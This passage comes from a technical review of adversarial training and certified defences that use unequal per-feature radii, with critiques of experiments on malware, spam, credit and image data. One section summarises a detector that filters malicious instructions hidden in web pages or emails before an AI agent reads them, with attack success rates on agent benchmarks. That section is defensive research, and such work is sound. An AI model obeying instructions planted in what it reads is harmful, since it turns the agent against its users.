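
For standardised features in the Gaussian model with equally common classes, the correlation rule makes the radii proportional to the gap between the classes, because a feature's correlation with the label equals the distance of its class averages from zero. Adversarial training over a box with these radii gives the same classifier as standard training. With the ellipse used in these experiments, the best classifier instead puts less weight on the features that separate the classes best.

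A simpler option is a mask, which lets the attack change only the features that a real attacker can change. The paper defines the mask as a diagonal matrix Ω with nonzero entries only for those features. But a zero entry puts no limit on a feature, so the constraint as written would limit the changeable features and leave the others unlimited. In practice, the paper applies the perturbation only to the changeable features.

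The last choice limits the Mahalanobis distance, using the covariance of either all the training data or only the class that the attacker wants to imitate, such as harmless files. After standardisation, every feature has a variance of 1, so the covariance of the full dataset only adds information about correlations. The covariance of the target class also gives small radii to features that vary little among harmless files.

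The justification for the Mahalanobis limit is a theorem that, for Gaussian data, tighter limits give more realistic adversarial examples. But the proof evaluates the Gaussian density at the perturbation, not at the perturbed example. It therefore shows that the perturbation resembles normal variation, but adding such a perturbation to an unusual malicious file doesn't make the file look like a real harmless one.

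### When the rules disagree

Suppose spam and legitimate accounts are equally common on a social network, and a classifier uses three features. The correlations are absolute values.

| Feature | Standard deviation | Correlation with label | Gap between classes | Can a spammer change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | 2.5 years | 0.6 | 3 years between averages | No |
| Username length | 3 characters | 0 | None | Yes |
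| Posts per day | 3.5 posts | 0 | 5 posts | Yes |

Legitimate accounts make five posts a day, while half the spam accounts make none and the other half make ten. The number of posts therefore identifies spam perfectly, although its correlation with the label is zero.

Radii based on spread treat the three features about equally. The correlation rule lets the attack change only the account's age, the one feature a spammer can't change. A rule based on class separation gives a radius to age and posts but not to username length. Shapley values would probably also favour posts if the model had learned to use that feature.

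In spam detection, the radius for each feature should depend on how much the attacker can change it, because a new username or posting rate doesn't change the true label. A large radius for account age, which spammers can't easily change, would make the model rely less on a reliable feature for no benefit. Where changing the input can change the true label, as with handwritten digits, the radius should also depend on the gap between the classes.

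### Tests on malware, loans and spam

Erdemir and colleagues compared their methods with uniform ℓ2 PGD training on four datasets, using small fully connected networks. They chose ε for each method so that the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations, called the average distortion here, was about the same across methods. They perturbed only examples from the class that an attacker would want to disguise, and only 90% of those. The defence success rate is the share of attacked examples from this class that the model still detects.

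Perturbing one class makes the model more likely to raise an alarm. In the Gaussian model with equal covariances, exact training against Mahalanobis attacks on one class would keep the standard classifier's weights and change only its threshold. A natural baseline would therefore be a standard classifier with a lower alarm threshold, but the experiments don't include one.

EMBER is a dataset of Windows programs with 2,381 features, 600,000 labelled training samples and 200,000 test samples. The test used 9,000 modified malware files. Some attacks added bytes until a chosen model's score fell, while others padded the file with a constant or with text from a harmless program. The changes affected only three groups of features, and the mask allowed perturbations only in those groups. An ordinary network had a defence success rate of 73%.

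| Average distortion | Uniform | Pearson | Mahalanobis, target class | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.7% | 85.3% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| 1 | 83.3% | 85.7% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| 6.7 | 86.3% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| 11 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| 18 | 90.2% | 90.5% | 90.7% | 94.8% |
| 25 | 88.4% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 95.8% |

Every method with unequal radii beats uniform training at the same average distortion, but most of the advantage disappears when uniform training uses its best radius. It then reaches 90.2%, compared with 90.9% for the best method that sets Ω from the data.

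The mask's advantage is much larger, at 5.6 points between the best results. The mask also uses knowledge of the attack that the other methods lack, and it changes the direction of the perturbation even with plain-gradient steps, because it removes the fixed features from the gradient. Adversarial training didn't help against every attack, though. The ordinary network missed 35 of every 1,000 files padded with zeros, and no uniform or masked model did better.

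These attacks also didn't adapt to the defences. The byte-adding attacks targeted an ordinary network, a uniformly trained network and a tree-based model. An attack aimed directly at a model trained with unequal radii might succeed more often.

The PDF malware test used 110,841 samples with 135 features and the EvadeML attack, which can add, remove and swap objects in a file. Defence success was 11.1% with standard training, 87.4% with uniform adversarial training and 92.9% with the target-class Mahalanobis method. Clean accuracy was 97.6% and 97.8% for the two adversarially trained models. Both did best at an average distortion of 1, so in this test the gain remains when each method uses its best setting.

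German Credit gives weaker evidence. The test used 155 attacks on applicants with bad credit risk, so each attack counts for about 0.65 percentage points. At an average distortion of 0.3, the target-class method detected 69.0% of the attacks and uniform training detected 66.4%, a difference of about four attacks. Both did best at a distortion of 1, where the difference was 0.4 points. Clean accuracy was 69.7% with standard training and about 65% after the strongest adversarial training, while approving everyone would be about 70% accurate because 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks.

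The Twitter spam dataset has 41,354 samples with 31 features each. The attack fits a simple model to explain the classifier's decision, then uses that explanation to make a spam account look legitimate. An ordinary network detected 17.5% of the attacked accounts.

| Average distortion | Uniform | Pearson | Mahalanobis, all data | Mahalanobis, target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34.4% | 36.0% | 36.7% | 38.3% |
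| 0.3 | 58.3% | 65.0% | 69.4% | 67.9% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 87.3% | 85.3% | 86.8% |
| 0.7 | 89.6% | 90.7% | 89.8% | 89.1% |
| 1 | 87.3% | 92.0% | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The target-class method is half a point behind uniform training at a distortion of 0.7, although Erdemir and colleagues say that the unequal methods do better at every distortion. At 1, uniform training has started to get worse while the other methods are still improving, so they seem less sensitive to a radius that is too large. The best Mahalanobis result is 3.7 points above the best uniform result, but its clean accuracy is 1.4 points lower.

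### Results against uniform attacks

On Twitter spam, Erdemir and colleagues found that a model trained with unequal radii did better against a uniform attack than one trained on that attack, though it would normally be expected to do worse. The table shows defence success against uniform PGD with a radius of 0.5. The middle method must satisfy both the Mahalanobis limit and the uniform limit.

| Average training distortion | Uniform | Both limits | Mahalanobis, target class |
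|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.6% | 24.4% | 35.0% |
| 0.3 | 30.5% | 47.9% | 61.8% |
| 0.5 | 88.0% | 89.3% | 89.5% |
| 1 | 90.2% | 91.4% | 93.3% |

The largest difference is 31 points, at a training distortion of 0.3. But raising the uniform radius from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 57 points, so a uniform radius of about 0.4 might have matched the Mahalanobis result. Methods with the same average distortion can also have different largest perturbations, because a uniform attack usually takes every example to the same limit, while a Mahalanobis attack moves some examples further than others. This may explain part of the advantage, since adding the uniform limit removed nearly half of it.

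At a training distortion of 0.5, which matches the test radius, the difference is only 1.5 points. The Mahalanobis method still does better at a distortion of 1, which is more convincing because uniform training then uses a radius larger than the test radius.

The target-class method also did better against four other standard attacks. For models trained at a distortion of 1.5, its defence success was 98.4% against DeepFool and 73.0% against C&W, compared with 64.5% and 59.7% for uniform training. One-step attacks with a limit of 0.5 were surprisingly strong, reducing the uniform model trained at 0.5 to 27.1%, while PGD at 0.5 left it at 88.0%. The one-step limit probably applied to each feature separately, which allows an ℓ2 length of up to 2.8 over 31 features.

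### Matching the weight penalty to the attack

Unequal radii also affect how training should penalise large weights. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) analyse linear classifiers trained against Mahalanobis attacks when the numbers of examples and features are both large. They calculate clean and robust error for different combinations of attack and weight penalty. The attack matrix can differ from the data covariance, but the calculation assumes that both have the same principal directions.

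For a linear classifier with weights w, an attack limited by ‖Ωδ‖₂ ≤ ε can lower the score by at most ε√(wᵀ(ΩᵀΩ)⁻¹w). The square root is the dual of the attack norm, evaluated at w, and Vilucchio and colleagues find that penalising it gives the best robustness. Ordinary weight decay penalises every weight equally, but if two features have radii of 0.1 and 0.5, the dual-norm penalty is 25 times as strong on the second feature's squared weight as on the first's, because an attacker can do more damage through the second feature.

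They also derive a bound on the difference between robust error on training data and on new data. One part of the bound grows with ε and depends on how well the penalty matches the attack. In simulations with 1,000 features, the matching penalty had the lowest robust error at several attack strengths, and its advantage grew with the radius.

On a linear model with scaled inputs, ordinary weight decay penalises ‖(Ω⁻¹)ᵀw‖₂², which equals wᵀ(ΩᵀΩ)⁻¹w, the penalty that matches the attack. If only the attack changes and the inputs stay unscaled, ordinary weight decay no longer matches it, which is a practical reason to scale the inputs instead.

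Under uniform ℓ∞ attacks, the best penalty also moved gradually from the ℓ2 norm of the weights towards the ℓ1 norm, the dual of ℓ∞, as ε grew. These results help with training once someone has chosen Ω, but they don't show which Ω describes a real attacker. They also cover only linear models and are most relevant when data is scarce.

### One radius for each block of features

Some inputs have too many features to set each radius sensibly, but the features fall into natural groups. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, use one radius per group in a detector that protects AI agents from instructions that attackers hide in web pages or emails. The detector removes sentences that look malicious before the agent reads them.

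The detector represents each sentence by two blocks of 1,024 numbers. The first block encodes the sentence alone. The second measures how much the sentence changes the encoding of the user's request and the surrounding text. The blocks may have different scales, so each gets a radius equal to 25% of its mean absolute value. This is the same as dividing each block by that mean and using a uniform radius of 0.25. Training perturbs only malicious examples, as in the malware tests, and uses a single ℓ∞ step from a random starting point.

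The setting α controls the weight of the perturbed examples in the loss. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, attacks that adapted to the detector succeeded 8.0% of the time without adversarial training and 4.2% of the time with α = 0.01. But the agent also completed fewer tasks when there was no attack, down from 57.6% to 49.4%. On the harder AgentDyn benchmark, α = 0.05 reduced the attack success rate from 8.6% to 2.9% and the share of tasks completed from 36.7% to 7.0%.

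Liu and colleagues also trained the detector on malicious instructions that a language model had rewritten. On AgentDojo with α = 0.01, this gave similar results, with attacks succeeding 3.8% of the time and the agent completing 50.5% of tasks. Perturbing the encodings can therefore protect against real changes in wording, even though a perturbed encoding may not correspond to any sentence. But Liu and colleagues didn't compare block-wise radii with a single shared radius, so the benefit of separate radii is unknown. Both radii also depend on the scale of the encodings, not on how far an attacker's rewording can move them.

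### Perturbation sets learned from examples

An ellipsoid with a fixed Ω has the same shape around every input. A change in lighting, for example, affects an image differently depending on where its surfaces and shadows are. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learn the set from pairs of examples, each consisting of an original and a perturbed version. They define it as

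$$S(x)=\{g(z,x):\ \lVert z\rVert\le\varepsilon\}$$

Here g is a generator, a network that turns an input x and a short code z into a perturbed version of x. It is unrelated to the gradient above. The codes form an ordinary ball, but the generator can map that ball to a different shape around each input, so how far the learned set extends can depend on both the direction and the input. If g(z, x) were x + Az for an invertible matrix A, the set would be an ellipsoid with Ω = A⁻¹.

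The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, one network turns the difference between the original and perturbed versions into a code, and the generator reconstructs the perturbed version from the original and that code. Wong and Kolter prove that if this model is trained well enough, the set contains a close approximation of each real perturbation, and random codes produce such perturbations with reasonably high probability.

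They tested the method on rotated, shifted and skewed digits, on CIFAR-10 photographs with common corruptions, and on scenes photographed under different lighting. For the corrupted photographs, the approximation error was 0.005 with the best code in the ball and averaged 0.029 with random codes. They also report that training on learned sets improved robustness to corruption and lighting changes, and improved performance on unattacked data.

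This approach requires choosing data instead of choosing Ω. For the bearings, an engineer could measure the same bearing with the sensors mounted in slightly different ways and let the model learn how the two readings change together. The pairs have to represent the changes that matter, though, and measurements of accidental changes may reveal little about what a deliberate attacker would do. Neither property guarantees that every perturbation in the set preserves the label. A generator could reproduce all the real changes and also produce some that change an example's true class, especially if ε is too large.

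### Unequal smoothing against a uniform attack

The classifier, rather than the attack, can also treat features unequally. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* divides the input space into boxes and fits a simple curve to the data in each. The boxes can be longer in one dimension than in another, so the classifier can smooth each dimension by a different amount. The attack remains a uniform ℓ2 ball. The method chooses box sizes by their error under attack on held-out data, then combines classifiers from several random splits of the data by majority vote.

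One simulation compared boxes with a separate length for each input to boxes with equal lengths. The more likely class alternated in strips 0.2 wide along the first input, while the second input changed the probabilities only gradually. With 200, 400 or 600 examples, separate lengths gave noticeably lower error at small attack radii. This advantage shrank as the radius grew, and the two methods performed about equally at large radii.

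The narrow strips probably explain this. If the classifier followed the strips exactly, an attacker at the largest radius, 0.08, could push 64% of inputs across the edge of a strip. A classifier that always predicted the more common class would be wrong only about 44% of the time, with or without an attack. At large radii, a classifier therefore does better under attack by ignoring much of the pattern, so fitting its shape more precisely helps little.

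The breast cancer test used three measurements from 569 cases, with every method trained at a radius of 0.08. Averaged over test radii from 0 to 0.08, the error was 6.4% for the smoothing method, 6.8% for PGD training and 7.0% for TRADES. The smoothing method performed about as well as the other two at small radii and better at larger ones. Because it was compared with neural networks rather than with a version that smoothed every dimension equally, the test doesn't show how much the separate box lengths contributed.

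## Certifying and comparing models with unequal radii

Robust accuracy over an ellipsoid and robust accuracy at a uniform ε measure robustness to different sets of perturbations. If the ellipsoid contains the ε-ball, a model's accuracy over the ellipsoid can't be higher than its accuracy over the ball. If neither set contains the other, either accuracy can be higher, and two classifiers can rank in opposite orders under the two measures, as they did in the Gaussian example.

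Researchers still compare such results by choosing a measure of size and making it equal for both sets, but the comparison depends heavily on which measure they choose. In the Gaussian example, the standard classifier has a robust accuracy of 96.6% over an ellipse with radii of 0.1 on the narrow feature and 0.5 on the wide one. The table shows the uniform ℓ2 radius that counts as the same size under each of four rules, and the classifier's robust accuracy at that radius.

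| What the rule matches | Uniform ℓ2 radius | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ball inside the ellipse | 0.10 | 98.2% |
| Volume | 0.22 | 88.8% |
| Average distortion | 0.36 | 59.0% |
| Smallest ball around the ellipse | 0.50 | 21.9% |

Only the two balls that fit inside or around the ellipse give guaranteed bounds on the 96.6%.

Erdemir and colleagues match the average distortion in their defence tests. This assumes that the ℓ2 length of the perturbation in standardised units measures an attacker's effort, and that the average length matters more than the longest. The average also depends on the model. Against a classifier that uses only the wide feature, the strongest attack in the same ellipse has a length of 0.5 instead of 0.36, so the matching uniform radius would be 0.5.

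Matching by volume assumes that protection is equally valuable in every direction. Halving one radius and doubling another leaves the volume unchanged, even if an attacker can use only one of the two features. But changing a feature's units multiplies all volumes by the same factor, so the ratio between two volumes doesn't depend on the units, unlike the ratio between two average distortions.

For sets of the same type, such as two ellipsoids, the geometric mean of the radii gives the same ranking as volume and is much easier to read. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates, a geometric mean that is 10% larger corresponds to a volume about 10¹²⁷ times larger. However, doubling just one of the 3,072 radii raises the geometric mean by only 0.02%, even if that coordinate is the one an attacker would use.

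### The largest safe box around an input

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the model's prediction. A certification method can also search for the largest set it can prove safe, and the shape of that set shows which directions the model is sensitive to.

Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, search for the box with the largest volume:

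$$\max_{\varepsilon}\ \sum_j\log\varepsilon_j\quad\text{such that}\quad l_c(\varepsilon)-u_k(\varepsilon)\ge\kappa\ \text{ for every wrong class }k$$

Here ε_j is how far the box extends on each side of the input along feature j. Anywhere in the box, the true class's score is at least l_c and class k's score is at most u_k. The small constant κ keeps the true class's score strictly above class k's.

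The method bounds the network's final scores by enclosing each nonlinear unit between two parallel lines and combining these lines layer by layer. A ReLU, for example, outputs its input x if x is positive and zero otherwise. If x lies between −1 and 1, the output lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. The method adjusts the box by gradient steps, then shrinks it by 1% at a time until the proof holds. Because the bounds are conservative, the true safe box may be larger.

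For a linear classifier, the box with the largest volume divides the score equally among the features. In the Gaussian example, the standard classifier has weights of 5 and 1 on the two features and gives the average of class +1 a score of 2. The largest uniform box around that average extends 0.33 in each direction. The largest unequal box extends 0.2 along the narrow feature and 1.0 along the wide one, with a geometric mean of 0.45. It has more volume but protects the narrow feature less, so it doesn't contain the uniform box.

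### What the boxes show about trained models

Liu and colleagues compared standard networks with networks trained against PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, on pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. For one randomly chosen MNIST image, the standard network's uniform bound was 0.0402, and the geometric mean of its unequal bounds was 0.0450, or 12% larger. For the PGD-trained network, the uniform bound was 0.0568 and the geometric mean was 0.1462, or 2.6 times as large. Averages over the test sets show the same pattern.

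| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Uniform bound | Geometric mean of unequal bounds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 98.0% | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.1 |
| MNIST | PGD | 98.9% | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 90.4% | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 88.4% | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | Standard | 84.3% | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.3 |
| SVHN | PGD | 78.2% | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.2 |

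The robust networks' margins therefore depend more on direction, although their training used the same radius for every pixel. For the single MNIST image, some of the robust network's bounds were as large as 0.4, four times the training radius. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made margins less even across frequencies.

Liu and colleagues conclude that robust models drop irrelevant features and rely on fewer features overall. But a model can also drop useful features. In the Gaussian example, uniform training at 0.2 gives the narrow feature no weight, so the safe box is unbounded in that direction and has infinite volume. On MNIST, clean accuracy didn't fall, so the robust network probably lost little useful information. On SVHN it fell by six points, which makes it more plausible that the robust network dropped useful features. Loose bounds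 could also explain some of the difference between networks.

The boxes reflect the task to some extent. Liu and colleagues trained networks to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, which differ mainly in the horizontal stroke at the top of the 7. The robust network's bounds were small around that stroke and large along the vertical stroke that both digits share, while the standard network's bounds looked like noise.

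They also compared the shapes of the boxes around different MNIST test images using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two boxes have the same proportions. The average over all pairs was 0.977 for the standard network and 0.996 for the robust one, and the lowest values were 0.50 and 0.91, respectively. For random boxes, the average would be about 0.75. The robust network's relative sensitivity to different pixels was therefore almost the same across the test images. Cosine similarity ignores size, so the boxes could still be much larger around some images than others. A single matrix Ω could describe their shape but not any differences in size.

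### Smoothing with unequal noise

Bounds like these get looser in deeper networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and predicts the most common output class. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every direction, if that class makes up a fraction p of the outputs, the prediction can't change within an ℓ2 distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function used earlier.

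This radius comes from the worst-case classifier, which has a straight boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Moving the input r standard deviations towards that boundary lowers the winning share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r). The share stays above one half when r < Φ⁻¹(p).

Noise with a different spread in each direction requires only a change of coordinates. Suppose the noise n has covariance Σ. It can be written as Σ^{1/2}u, where u is standard normal noise. Now define new coordinates z = Σ^{-1/2}x and a new classifier f̃(z) = f(Σ^{1/2}z). Then

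$$f(x+n)=\tilde f(z+u)$$

so the vote is the same in both coordinate systems, and in the new one the noise is equal in all directions. A perturbation δ of x becomes Σ^{-1/2}δ, whose length is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). Applying the ordinary certificate with σ = 1 gives

$$\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\ \le\ \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

with strict inequality needed to rule out a tie. The certified region is an ellipsoid that extends furthest where the noise is greatest. If the noise has standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 on two features and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the ellipse has radii of 0.23 and 1.16.

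In practice, p is a lower confidence bound estimated from a finite number of votes, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the bound at 99.9% confidence is slightly below 1, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8 standard deviations of the noise.

### A theorem with the wrong quantile

Erdemir and colleagues' smoothing theorem has the same left-hand side, but it replaces Φ⁻¹(p) with a quantile of the chi distribution minus that distribution's median. The chi distribution describes the length of a standard normal noise vector. However, their proof projects the noise onto the direction of the perturbation, and this projection is normally distributed, so the correct limit is Φ⁻¹(p).

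The mistake makes the certificate smaller than necessary but still valid. The length of the noise vector varies less than a single component does, so the chi expression is below Φ⁻¹(p) for p between one half and 1. For the 31 features in the Twitter spam data and p = 0.99, it gives 1.72 instead of 2.33. If the code used the chi formula, the smoothing results understate how many examples the method could certify.

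The table shows the percentage of examples certified by smoothing for two models, one trained with uniform perturbations and one with the target-class Mahalanobis limit. The average distortion was 5 in training and 2.8 in certification.

| Noise used for certification | Uniform training | Mahalanobis training |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 51.0% | 61.8% |
| Pearson | 61.1% | 67.1% |
| Shapley | 64.2% | 71.3% |
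| Mahalanobis, all data | 65.7% | 85.3% |
| Mahalanobis, target class | 66.5% | 90.1% |

Each row uses one type of noise, and the model trained with unequal perturbations does better in every row, including the one with uniform noise. The regions differ between rows and are matched only by average distortion, so the increase from 61.8% to 90.1% down a column doesn't mean that the same model has become more robust.

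### Linear programming on the spam data

Erdemir and colleagues also certify networks by linear programming. They replace each ReLU with linear constraints that allow every output it could produce, then find the smallest lead the true class could have over the other class. They certify the example if that lead is positive. Unequal radii change only the term for the input perturbation, from ε‖ν‖ to ε‖Ω⁻¹ν‖ in the dual norm, where ν measures how strongly the bound depends on each input feature.

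They tested 1,000 spam accounts with ε = 0.3 in both training and certification. With the uniform certificate, they certified 34.7% of accounts for the uniformly trained model and 43.0% for the Mahalanobis one. The difference was much smaller with unequal certificates, such as the Mahalanobis certificate (80.2% and 81.3%).

The paper interprets the higher percentages and larger leads under the unequal certificates as a sign of tighter bounds. That would be true if all the certificates covered the same perturbations, but they don't, and the paper doesn't report matching their sizes for this test.

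The Pearson result is also hard to reconcile with the definition of Ω. Erdemir and colleagues divide its diagonal entries by their overall length, so no entry exceeds 1. At the same ε, the Pearson set then contains the uniform ball and should be harder to certify. Yet the share certified for the uniformly trained model rises from 34.7% to 76.8%. The experiment probably used a different scale for Ω or ε, so we can't tell from these percentages how much unequal certificates help.

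### An ellipsoid for each image

Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, choose a separate ellipsoid for each test image. With noise of standard deviation σ_i on pixel i, the ellipsoid has radius rσ_i along that pixel, where r depends on the votes. ANCER solves

$$\max_{\sigma}\ r\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i\Big)^{1/d}\quad\text{such that}\quad r\,\min_i\sigma_i\ \ge\ r_{\text{iso}}$$

ANCER aims to maximise the geometric mean of the ellipsoid's radii, which the paper calls the proxy radius, while keeping the smallest radius at least as large as r_iso, the best radius found with equal noise on every pixel. Any ellipsoid that satisfies this constraint contains the ordinary certified ball, so it improves on that certificate without giving up any protection. In practice, ANCER solves a relaxed version of this problem.

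Eiras and colleagues report both the proxy radius and the ordinary radius, which is the smallest radius of the ellipsoid. The table gives averages over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero. It also gives the share of images classified correctly with an ordinary radius of at least 1.0. MACER is a training method designed to increase the certified radius.

| Dataset and network | Noise at test time | Average ordinary radius | Average proxy radius | Certified at 1.0 |
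|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise training, ℓ2 | Equal, fixed | 0.722 | 0.722 | 27% |
| | Equal, chosen per image | 1.117 | 1.117 | 39% |
| | ANCER | 1.449 | 1.772 | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, MACER, ℓ2 | Equal, fixed | 0.970 | 0.970 | 37% |
| | Equal, chosen per image | 1.007 | 1.007 | 40% |
| | ANCER | 1.136 | 1.481 | 34% |
| ImageNet, noise training, ℓ2 | Equal, fixed | 1.098 | 1.098 | 41% |
| | Equal, chosen per image | 1.234 | 1.234 | 46% |
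| | ANCER | 1.810 | 1.981 | 62% |
| ImageNet, noise training, ℓ1 | Equal, fixed | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0% |
| | Equal, chosen per image | 0.729 | 0.729 | 46% |
| | ANCER | 0.730 | 1.513 | 48% |

The larger ordinary radii under ℓ2 attacks are the more useful result, because they also mean more protection against a uniform attack. But ANCER starts from the equal-noise solution and runs another 100 optimisation steps, so some of the gain could come from searching longer. For ℓ1 attacks on ImageNet, by contrast, the proxy radius doubles but protection in the weakest direction hardly changes.

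A method that chooses noise for each image would choose different noise for an attacker's input x + δ than for x, so the certificate for x would apply to a different classifier. ANCER solves this problem by storing earlier inputs with their certified regions and checking new inputs against them. In the reported results, it abstains whenever two regions overlap. The running time grows with the number of stored regions, so Eiras and colleagues recommend the method for offline use.

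### Noise chosen by a network

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) extends the change of coordinates to other noise distributions and norms. Its method, UCAN, can convert any existing smoothing certificate for equal noise into one for unequal noise. It can also use noise with a nonzero mean, since the certificate depends only on how the votes change when the input moves.

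UCAN can set the noise by a fixed pattern, such as less noise at the centre of an image than at the edges. It can also learn one noise map for a whole dataset, or use a small network to produce a map for each image. The main results use the last option. The table gives certified accuracy at different ℓ2 radii, with the best earlier result at each radius.

| Dataset | Radius | Best earlier method | UCAN, ordinary radius | UCAN, geometric mean |
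|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.25 | 40% | 97% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 53% | 77% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.25 | 23% | 65% | 57% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 62% | 58% | 62% |
| ImageNet | 3.50 | 19% | 38% | 42% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy is lower when measured by the geometric mean of an ellipsoid's radii than by its smallest radius, even though the geometric mean can't be below the smallest radius. The two columns probably come from different models, because Hong and colleagues describe one training loss that favours the smallest radius and another that favours the geometric mean.

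The 53% for CIFAR-10 is ANCER's result with a noise-trained network. Hong and colleagues' table lists 34% for ANCER at that radius, its result with the MACER network. But their stated improvement of 45.3% matches the relative increase from 53% to 77%.

A bigger problem is that these results use noise chosen from the clean image and keep it fixed while the image is perturbed. The certificate is sound for a classifier that already knows which noise to use. Hong and colleagues argue that fixing the noise makes it sound without any memory, but a deployed model receives only x + δ, and their prediction algorithm would generate the noise from that perturbed image.

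The shifted average shows how much this could matter. Suppose the network that sets the noise classifies the clean image correctly and shifts it far towards a typical image of the predicted class. The vote would then be nearly unanimous even under strong noise, and the certificate would cover a very large region. But an attack could still change the prediction by altering the shift. This is an extreme case because UCAN limits the size of its shifts, but Hong and colleagues observe large shifts that compensate for strong noise.

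The ℓ∞ results are another reason for caution. UCAN reports 70% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. This matches its ℓ2 result at 1.75, because an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74. Fakorede and colleagues' vulnerability-aware training reached 54.2% under AutoAttack at the same ℓ∞ radius. Certified accuracy is normally lower than accuracy under attack, because a certificate must cover every possible attack.

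Fixed patterns and dataset-wide noise maps avoid this problem because they apply the same noise to a clean image and an attacked one. Their gains in ordinary radius were small, and the fixed pattern did worse than equal noise on CIFAR-10, but the dataset-wide map greatly increased the geometric mean. So when the method doesn't depend on knowing the clean image, most of the benefit is in volume rather than in protection against the worst direction.

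### Volume and the attacker's limits

The main objection to using volume is that the extra volume may lie in directions no attacker would use. A model that ignores the border pixels of MNIST digits can tolerate large changes there, but such changes are not useful attacks. Volume also treats protection at the border as making up equally for weaker protection of the strokes. Hong and colleagues themselves call the geometric mean an auxiliary measure, not a formal guarantee.

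The objection is strongest when the attacker can perturb every feature equally. In malware and spam detection, attackers can change some features more than others, so extra volume is useful if it lies in directions they can use. In Erdemir and colleagues' example, a malicious Android app needs permission to use the phone's location service, so protection is useful only against changes that keep that permission.

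Volume is the wrong measure if the attacker's limits are known. Suppose an attacker can change the first feature by up to 0.5 and can't change the second. A certified ellipse with radii of 1.16 for the first feature and 0.23 for the second covers every possible attack, but one with the radii swapped does not. The usual summaries are the same for both ellipses, with a geometric mean of 0.52 and a smallest radius of 0.23.

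A direct test is whether the certified region contains everything the attacker can do. If the attacker can change each feature i by up to a_i, all at once, an ellipsoid with radii r_i along the features contains every attack when

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{a_i}{r_i}\right)^2\le 1$$

Smoothing can also use these limits from the start, by adding noise to each feature in proportion to a_i and none to the features the attacker can't change. The noise then doesn't depend on the input, so the certificate needs no memory and still applies when the model receives only the attacked input. ANCER and UCAN instead choose the ellipsoid that is easiest to certify for the model, which may differ greatly from the changes an attacker can make.
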